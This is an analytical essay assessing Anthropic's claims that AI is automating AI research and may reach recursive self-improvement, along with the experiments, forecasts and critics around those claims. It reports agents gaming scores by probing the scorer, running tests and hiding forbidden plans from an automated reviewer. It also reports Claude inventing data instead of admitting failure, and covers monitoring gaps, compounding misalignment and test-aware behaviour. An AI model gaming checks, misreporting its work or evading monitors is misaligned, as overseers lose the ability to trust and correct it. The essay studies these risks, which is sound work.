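The floor is how well the weak model does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would do so 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A method that leaves the strong model below 60% has a negative score.

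Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days. Given the floor and ceiling above, those results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents worked far more hours than the two researchers. If both researchers worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and were free to invent new ones. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about what two people would achieve in 800 hours, but it does show that agents can now do 800 hours of competent searching quite cheaply.

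The nine agents each worked in an isolated workspace but shared a forum and a store of code. They proposed ideas, tested them on a small scale and dropped most of those that failed. One of their methods estimates how likely the weak model's label is to be wrong on each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's initial prediction, and trains on the corrected labels. It recovered 78% of the gap. Another, which recovered 75%, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best match how the strong model internally groups the text. Wen and colleagues thought most of the ideas were simple and intuitive but described this second method as "alien". They had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

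People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score. Anthropic explains in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its account of the experiment, that the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success. Favaro and Clark write that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", which is accurate but makes the role sound smaller than it was. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the people had, or less than 69%. If that one comparison is reliable, a few sentences of human guidance increased the agents' recovery by more than a quarter of the gap.

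Agents did worse when given more detailed guidance. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had made agents follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code to full experiment. Agents with no prescribed steps first ran a quick, small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In a side task on mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and stopped using the weak model. In a side task on coding, where the models had to judge whether a program was right, an agent ran the program against tests instead. Agents used the scoring system to find the correct answers to the five examples they were least sure of, by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating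 entries.

Some of the 97% score probably reflects tuning to the particular test. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep adjusting their methods, and even their random starting values, to raise their score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers took the agents' two best methods for chat replies and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, still twice what the human-tuned methods recovered. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

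The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The model improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method behind the 97% figure was apparently never tested this way. The method relies on the strong model's initial judgments, and Sonnet 4's judgments about Anthropic's data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of getting those judgments was too simple. One failed trial of one method can't settle whether such methods work on large models, but the experiment has so far produced no gain for Anthropic's own models.

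Wen and colleagues suggest more broadly that trying many different ideas may make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours and is scored automatically, as in their experiment, but less so when a single experiment ties up thousands of chips for weeks and a bad choice is expensive.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study that it presents as building on this one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents never saw the test questions, each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip, and a check rejected any method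 that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

This study had a better human baseline. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and they covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is how the agents spent most of their time. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

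They also started some agents from the researchers' ideas and found that it didn't help. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, where vague starting points helped a lot. Newer models may need less guidance. Or the problems may explain the difference, because bad behaviours like sycophancy already have a large literature, which the agents read before they began. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach.

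The agents' gains transferred better this time, holding on tests the agents hadn't optimised for and on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also worked on an Anthropic model, an early version of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The two results are not as close as they look, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, whereas the released model's training had to deal with far more than ten behaviours. It is still a much stronger result on a large model than the earlier half-point difference, which was within the noise.

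Cheating seems to have become rarer, though the researchers may just have caught less of it. A monitoring system, also built on Claude, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, much as Mythos Preview had rerun identical code. In eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on high scores could behave worse.

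### Choosing the next step

When Claude speeds up code or tests a training method, it can use a score to see whether an idea worked, but a researcher usually has to decide what to try next without such a score. To test this kind of decision, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing.

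Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a direction that led the work off course before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

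With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the 13-point improvement is probably real.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a weak choice. If you collected the positions in which one chess player blundered and asked an equally good player what to play, the second would usually find a better move. The same would happen with the roles reversed. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this, and say that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. In a footnote, they report that on another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

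The two rates can be combined. If a share $p$ of all moments are detours and the rest are strong choices, Claude's suggestion wins overall at a rate of

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p)$$

This is above one half only if $p$ is greater than 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68%. If one moment in five is a detour, Claude wins 29% of the time, and if half of them are, it wins 42%. So Claude would have better judgement overall only if Anthropic's researchers were going off course more than two thirds of the time, which is hard to believe given that they finish their projects. The calculation is rough, because many real moments fall between a detour and a strong choice. The 20% is also a figure for the models in general, not for Mythos Preview in particular. But even if Mythos Preview won 30% of the moments where the researcher made a strong choice, the threshold would only fall to 59%.

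A model with worse judgement than a researcher can still give useful advice. But researchers don't know beforehand which of their choices will turn out to be detours, so to benefit they would have to recognise the good suggestions and reject the roughly four in five that don't improve on a strong choice of their own.

Using Claude to judge Claude raises a separate doubt, since the judge might favour suggestions that resemble what it would have written. Anthropic included the 127 strong moments as a check on this. The check rules out blatant favouritism, because a judge that always preferred Claude would have preferred it there too.

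The 20% figure for the strong moments doesn't rule out a milder bias towards Claude, because the judge knew how each session had ended. At a detour, it had seen the researcher's choice go wrong but didn't know where the model's suggestion would have led. A sensible untried idea easily looks better than one that has visibly failed. At the strong moments, the same knowledge favoured the researcher. Hindsight would therefore raise the 64% figure for detours and lower the 20%, which could hide a slight preference for Claude. Human experts who didn't know the outcome or the source of each suggestion would be better judges, and trying out the suggestions would be better still.

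The comparison between Claude models is more reliable, since they all faced the same moments. It is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview avoids this set of mistakes more often than Opus 4.5 did. Favaro and Clark treat it as an early sign that research taste may be learned like other skills. They reason that day-to-day research is largely a series of such next-step decisions. But the test covers only small decisions, such as which setting to check after a crash, and not much larger ones, such as what a team should study for the next three months.

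Other tests of judgement suggest that Claude is improving but is still behind experts. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, outside testers gave it a machine-learning problem with no published solution. They thought the problem would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time, but the testers also blamed poor judgement about which of its ideas were good, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions.

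Anthropic has since built an internal test called CoBench, which resembles the next-step test but has known answers. A model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found, so the score depends less on the grader's judgment. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that in September 2026.

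METR assessed Mythos 5.1 at about the same time and found it still below expert level at the tasks that required the most judgement, which were open-ended research and assessing conceptual arguments. The model had excelled at the contest to train a small model quickly, but METR suspects that much of AI research gives people sparser and more expensive feedback than such tests do, and so depends more on foresight.

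## Anthropic's three possible futures and its warning about control

Under the heading "What if we're wrong?", Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a model that is worse than experts at choosing what to study might never be able to build its own successor. If choosing problems matters most in research, Claude will remain only a capable assistant, however well it does everything else. They admit it is unclear whether today's training methods and model designs can produce that judgement, but they think AI development would keep speeding up even without it.

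### Whether progress depends on research taste

Favaro and Clark mainly reply that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this kind of work. They quote Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say that AI is automating more and more of the perspiration.

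Clark had made the argument at greater length a month earlier in his newsletter, Import AI. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but could still advance itself without them, though more slowly.

This is a reasonable reading of the field's history, but neither he nor Favaro measures how much progress came from each kind of work. Inspiration could be 1% of the effort and far more than 1% of the result, since years of incremental work consisted of scaling up one idea, the Transformer. Incremental work also needs judgement, because somebody has to decide what to scale up and which failures are worth fixing.

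Favaro and Clark then suppose that Claude never develops good taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which Favaro and Clark put at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Each researcher would steer far more work than before, and the two say this still implies "compounding acceleration". But a gain compounds only if it leads to further gains. If Claude lets each researcher steer five times as much work, the company speeds up once. To compound that speed-up, the company has to use it to build models that let the same researcher steer ten times as much, then twenty. This can continue only while people still have work to hand over.

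"When AI builds itself" also suggests that taste may be a skill models eventually learn, as they did with explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and working out what other people believe, which they were once bad at. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good. The next-step test supports the essay's view only for small decisions.

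### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures and say in words how likely they find them, without giving probabilities.

Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but accepts that growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. More data and compute may never produce good research judgement, so progress might have to wait for an idea that replaces the Transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short. Even then, Anthropic would expect large changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use today's models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity effort, Mythos Preview, for example, found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and patching them became harder than finding them.

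Anthropic doubts a stall because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not bent so far. That is weak evidence of when the curve might bend. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate. A doubling time of 4 months would have lengthened only to about 4.4 months, a change nobody could detect in data as noisy as METR's time horizons.

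Later evidence also counts against a stall, at least for now. METR's time horizons kept doubling through November 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reviewed Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 and observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A chip shortage could still stop the trend without any earlier sign in the time horizons.

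Favaro and Clark think we are probably heading into a future in which efficiency gains compound. In that future, AI does most of the development work, while people set the direction and judge the results. They imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population or run propaganda tailored to each person.

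Clark sometimes calls this recursive self-improvement too. He distinguished two meanings of the term in a June interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. The first is a company getting compounding returns from its own AI tools, which he said "is clearly happening now". The second is an AI system building itself entirely on its own, which he said had not happened. Only the second matches the essay's definition, so a listener could easily conclude that more has happened than Anthropic claims.

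Anthropic's later figures fit the future it thought likely. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September, estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude led 26% of this work in August, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. None of the work was fully autonomous.

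*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude investigate how much of each kind of task AI did. A separate Claude then rated AI's share of the work. Errors in the ratings probably don't explain all of such a large rise, but neither the rise nor the share of code that Claude writes measures acceleration.

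Favaro and Clark call a future of full recursive self-improvement plausible if current trends continue and AI acquires the inventiveness behind transformative human work. Progress would then depend on how much compute was available and how quickly AI found more efficient ways to use it. People would mostly check the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Favaro and Clark expect such systems to speed up other sciences, and robotics to follow soon after. Daily life would change more slowly because learning a drug's effects over decades, for example, would still take decades. All of this is conjecture, and they say they don't have good intuitions about such a world.

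Clark had been more specific in May. He gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He gave 2027 lower odds because he thought AI research needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. The odds are one person's judgement, but unlike the word "plausible", they come with a result that would count against his view. His milestone is easier to reach than full recursive self-improvement, because it requires only one successor, not a series.

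### Amdahl's law and code review

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before, and they soon take up most of the time. Favaro and Clark discuss this limit under its name in computing, Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. Suppose a share $p$ of the original time goes on work that becomes $s$ times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

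$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

The part that AI doesn't help with still takes $1-p$ of the original time, and the rest shrinks from $p$ to $p/s$. If AI makes 90% of the work 10 times as fast, the new time is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the old one, so the process is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the process is 10 times as fast, which is less than double the speed it reached with the tenfold speed-up.

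The law also limits what Claude could achieve without research taste. If setting direction is 5% of the work and only people can do it, a company can multiply its output by at most 20. At 1%, the limit is 100. A company of 100 people could therefore do the work of 10,000 only if people's share were 1% or less, and the work of 100,000 only if it were 0.1% or less. Otherwise people would have to set direction faster, or each decision would have to set much more work in motion. A chief executive's decisions already do that, but only because the managers below have good judgement of their own.

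Anthropic has already had this problem in code review, where an engineer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the company's software. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that each engineer's code output had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them carefully. At Anthropic, only 16% of proposed changes had been getting substantive comments.

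An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose writing code takes 80% of an engineer's time and reviewing it takes 20%. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the work takes 10% + 20% = 30% of the original time. The engineer is then only about 3.3 times as fast overall and spends two thirds of the time on review.

Clark gave another example on Odd Lots, where he said that an eightfold increase in code broke the system Anthropic uses to merge changes into its codebase, and engineers had to fix it. He expects this to keep happening, with people moving to each new bottleneck as it appears.

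Anthropic needed only some engineers' time to fix the merging system. Code review is a harder bottleneck to fix because it is also how people find out what the AI has done. Claude's automated reviews ease the bottleneck but make the company more dependent on AI to check AI.

### How people could lose control

Favaro and Clark begin their warning with what has already changed at Anthropic, where people write less code and spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude. They expect staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude writes it as well as they do. Some staff already find it hard to keep track. One employee quoted in the essay describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

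As AI produces more work, people can check a smaller share of it. ABC News reported that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The reviewers presumably see the worst cases, but only if the monitors rank them correctly.

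Checking can also require as much expertise as doing the work. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave an example in the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed. He asked Claude to download economic data, but it couldn't get the figures from before 2019. Instead of reporting the problem, it filled in numbers from its training, although he had repeatedly told it not to. He said that someone without the right background might not have noticed that the results looked wrong.

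Favaro and Clark conjecture that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A model that builds its successor may write the training data, grade the answers and design the safety tests, so a flaw in its behaviour could pass to the new model in several ways. But people and other models can also find and remove flaws between generations, so whether misalignment compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

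The table uses invented numbers to compare two cases. In both, the first model behaves badly in 0.1% of tasks. With each generation, that rate is multiplied by 1.5 in one case and by 0.8 in the other.

| Generations later | Rate multiplies by 1.5 | Rate multiplies by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.01% |

The two cases look much the same after one generation, but after ten the growing flaw is more than 500 times as common as the shrinking one. On Odd Lots, Clark said the world would need the option to slow down or pause if these behaviours became a hundred times as common with every new system. He said Anthropic had seen nothing like that. But the growing flaw in the table becomes 58 times as common without ever rising a hundredfold in one generation.

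Clark's arithmetic in *Automating AI Research* is less alarming than he makes it sound. He supposes that an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and that its errors accumulate with each generation. Its accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations and to about 60.6% after 500 (he gives 60.5%), but it is still 99% after ten. If each generation took four months, 50 would take nearly 17 years, though an AI system that built its successors unaided might be much faster. The danger over a few generations comes from flaws that cause further flaws, which his example leaves out.

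An experiment from October 2026 shows that something like this can happen on a small scale. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two open models that responded safely to 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", to each request. They then trained each model to respond to the original requests as it would with the remark added, and repeated this with the updated model. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, one model's compliance rose from 26% to 94%, and the other's from 31% to 97%.

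When the added text was "Do not help with my request", the models became safer or stayed about the same, so repetition alone wasn't the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the harmless remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round of training amplifies the change. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 32 billion parameters.

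The researchers reported each model at the stage of training where it scored worst, excluding models that had started to produce nonsense. Each round was a small update to the same model, whereas a company building a new generation would do much more training and testing. A developer who regularly checked whether the model still refused harmful requests would have noticed the change. A model that answers dangerous questions is unsafe, but it hasn't escaped anyone's control. Still, the experiment makes compounding more believable, because the models got worse without seeing any unsafe examples at the start.

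Favaro and Clark also think people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which trend they are on. Suppose a company tests each model from the table on 10,000 tasks. It would expect 10 failures from the first model and either 15 or 8 from the next, depending on the trend. Chance alone often moves such counts by three or four, so the two trends would be hard to tell apart at that point. By the third generation the expected counts are 34 and 5, which are easy to tell apart.

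This works only if the tests remain equally good at catching failures. If the true failure rate rises by half each generation while the share of failures that the tests catch falls by half, the company counts a quarter fewer failures each time and believes its models are getting safer. This could happen if models behave better when they recognise a test.

Favaro and Clark also describe a hopeful possibility. Models might be aligned enough, and have good enough research taste, to find solutions to alignment that people haven't. If they couldn't find any, they might be wise enough to stop development. Claude agents have already reduced some kinds of bad behaviour in small models, which gives some support to the idea that AI can help with alignment. But people gave those agents scores to improve. AI can improve capabilities quickly because they are easy to score. Much of alignment is hard to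 score, so automation may speed up capabilities more than alignment.

The essay gives no evidence that a model would choose to stop. The idea also assumes that the model is already aligned well enough to make that choice for the right reasons, and that the company would listen. If a model refused to build its successor, its developers would have to work out whether it did so because of a real danger or to avoid being replaced.

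## The sceptical case: automated coding is not self-improvement

The warning about control matters only if AI development is heading towards systems that build their successors. Many sceptics accept Anthropic's figures but doubt that development is heading there. They see a software company using very good tools on its own product, as software companies always have. Programmers often use a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip, to build the next version of the same compiler. A better compiler speeds that work up slightly, and nobody expects it to escape its programmers' control.

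In June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay a "bait and switch" in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, saying it raises the fear of losing control but shows only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He accepted the coding results and thought the argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University said that more AI-written code makes the technology helpful, not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

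Other reservations were milder. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, who expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said that, compared with some others, he was "not that RSI pilled", meaning not that convinced. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". These remarks come without reasons. Rao seems to dispute only the timing, but the essay dates the last stage of its timeline only as "20XX", so he may be disagreeing with forecasts like Clark's 60% by the end of 2028.

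### What counts as self-improvement

Marcus and Anthropic mean different things by RSI. Marcus means a useful coding tool that people can exploit, which already exists. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a person can, is harder and will require new ideas. Under the essay's definition of RSI, AGI is not obviously harder, because an AI system that could do all the research at an AI company would already have much of what Marcus says is missing.

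Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published a month before the essay, applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve "open-ended" RSI for a system that changes both itself and the standard by which it judges improvements. If the standard is fixed and external, they call the process bounded self-refinement, which is the subject of nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed.

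| Who | What the term means | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | An AI repeatedly rewrites its own code | No |
| Favaro and Clark | An AI designs and develops its successor without human help | No |
| Chen, Wang and Qu | An AI changes itself and its own standard of improvement | Hardly studied so far |
| Clark, on Odd Lots | A company gets compounding returns from its own AI tools | Yes, according to Clark |
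| Axios | AI helps speed up AI research | Anthropic reports early signs |
| Marcus | AI is a useful coding tool | Yes |

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Matt Heusser (2026) accuses AI companies of equivocation and says he thinks they benefit from this confusion. He says "recursive self-improvement" used to mean an AI that finds better and better algorithms for itself, and now means an AI that gathers data and runs the training of a new model. Companies can defend their claims using the new meaning while people still understand the old one.

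*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback Good described doesn't require one program to rewrite itself, since people, AI agents and automated tests could produce it together. This answers Heusser's complaint about the mechanism, because an AI that trained its own successor would raise the same concerns as one that edited itself. But the paper also warns that a larger role for AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. The term "self-improvement" can reasonably include training a successor, but it is misleading when applied to an AI that merely helps people.

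The essay mostly avoids stretching the term "recursive self-improvement", because Favaro and Clark define it strictly and say it hasn't happened. OpenAI has used it more loosely, writing that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. It then created an "RSI Index", whose tasks include debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese technology site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index in July, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of questions or their weights, and a score of 57.9% doesn't mean that the model is 57.9% of the way to RSI. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". The complaint that the term is being stretched is stronger now than it was in June.

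In November, the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked the more basic question of what the "self" is (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Today's agents are many copies of the same trained model, and something has to tell them which changes are improvements. He quotes Chen, Wang and Qu's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

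At Anthropic, the best candidate for the "self" in "self-improvement" is the whole company, including its staff, models, code and chips. Anthropic trained better models than Claude Opus 4 with a growing amount of help from Claude, but Claude Opus 4 didn't improve itself. Whether we call this self-improvement hardly matters for the question of how fast AI progresses, but it matters a great deal for control, because a "self" that includes the staff includes people who can stop the process.

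### People choose the goals and judge the results

Favaro and Clark agree with Marcus that people still direct the work, but reply that the human role is narrowing at each step. Huang, who defends the term in a newsletter, says the loop may be weak, partial and heavily supervised. He argues that once it exists, we should ask which parts still need people and how quickly those parts are shrinking.

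The human role has been shrinking fast, judging by the rise in the Claude-led share of Anthropic's research and development to 26% by August. Marcus's description of the evidence as "just faster coding" was incomplete in June, since the essay also covered agents that designed their own experiments. It is weaker now. He is still right that people are in charge, as none of the work in August was fully autonomous. The human role may also never shrink to nothing, because the last few per cent could be the hardest to automate.

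Huang's reply also assumes that a loop exists, which the sceptics dispute. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain what it would take to show one. They distinguish claims about a product, such as "the final system is better", from claims about the process that made it. The claim that matters most for recursion is that the newer system is better at making improvements. They call the test of this claim a swap test. Researchers let an older and a newer system each improve the same starting system on the same budget, then compare the results.

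Suppose an old system raises a program's score from 50 to 55, and a new system then raises it from 55 to 60. The program has improved twice, but we can't tell whether the new system is better at improving programs, because the two systems started from different scores. We could tell if the new system had also started from 50 and reached 60.

Few researchers have done this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of them, researchers tested the product on tasks they hadn't used to select it, but they checked the results of two or more complete reruns in only 22%. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point at a matched budget.

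The essay does better here than its critics allow. In the training-code test, every Claude model starts with the same slow code, and the newer ones make it much faster. The test comes close to changing only the model, though Anthropic doesn't show that each model used the same budget. It is decent evidence that newer Claudes are better at improving a small training program, but that program is not the next Claude. Showing the full loop would require an experiment that nobody is likely to fund, in which Anthropic built one model with an older Claude's help and another with a newer Claude's help, using the same staff, data and compute, and compared the two.

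Without such an experiment, it is hard to say how much Claude contributed to its successors. The technology site Tom's Hardware points out that the essay doesn't separate gains from the loop from those due to more compute, more data and human research. I. J. Good's argument depends on gains from the loop, but a company with good tools and a rapidly growing budget could produce the same charts with very few of them. This is the most damaging objection to the essay, and Favaro and Clark have no real answer to it. METR has since tried to estimate AI's contribution from the inside.

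Published research has gone part of the way towards self-improvement. The company Weco built AIDE², a system that improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. Huxiu reports that it ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on unseen tasks. No one has shown that the later versions were better at improving another version. Qingsong Wen (2026), in a different survey with the same title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, is slightly more positive about the field, concluding that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

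In June, Mollick (2026) suggested that outsiders could test for AI self-improvement indirectly, by looking at how often companies release products and models. If self-improvement works even in a very limited way, he reasoned, releases should become more frequent. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other companies, which makes him less of a sceptic than his remark about marketing suggests. Anthropic's later releases fit the pattern, since Mythos 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 came out 10 weeks after that. But a company can also release more often because it has more chips or ships smaller changes.

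### Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear scores

Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. He thinks the gains are still real, but that this training explains why they are concentrated in work a program can check, and why we shouldn't assume that models have also gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

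His best evidence is an experiment from August. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

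The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were bad. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but discarded them after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

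Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't unique to Opus 4.8. Some, such as leaving money unspent, look fixable. The more worrying failure for Anthropic's case is that the agents received accurate criticism and couldn't use it to find a better plan. Anthropic had already released a stronger model than Opus 4.8 by then, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

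Favaro and Clark would reply that most AI progress is incremental and doesn't need this kind of research. That defends their claim that AI speeds up progress, since an AI company can gain a lot from work with clear scores, but it doesn't defend full recursive self-improvement, where no person is left to do the other work.

Better automatic checks could extend what AI can do, within limits. Chen, Wang and Qu found that self-improvement works best where the check is most reliable, with formal proof checkers the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work the least. They divide setting research directions into judging whether a direction has worked, which better checks would help with, and choosing what is worth checking, which no checker can do.

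Salvaggio also worries that a closed system of similar agents would behave like a microphone next to its own speaker, repeating and amplifying whatever it started with. The weak-to-strong experiment showed a mild version of this, and the researchers mostly fixed it with a few vague sentences. That takes little effort when people are there to do it, and a model might learn to write such sentences itself.

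The objection about scores has grown stronger since June. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports it, and in November METR found that none of the AI tests it had models design were useful.

### Claude often judges Claude

Anthropic chose what to measure, and in several cases Claude graded the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why this is a problem even when nobody is trying to cheat. Language models tend to favour their own answers, and a fair test needs a grader that doesn't share the mistakes of whatever guided the system's development. They cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

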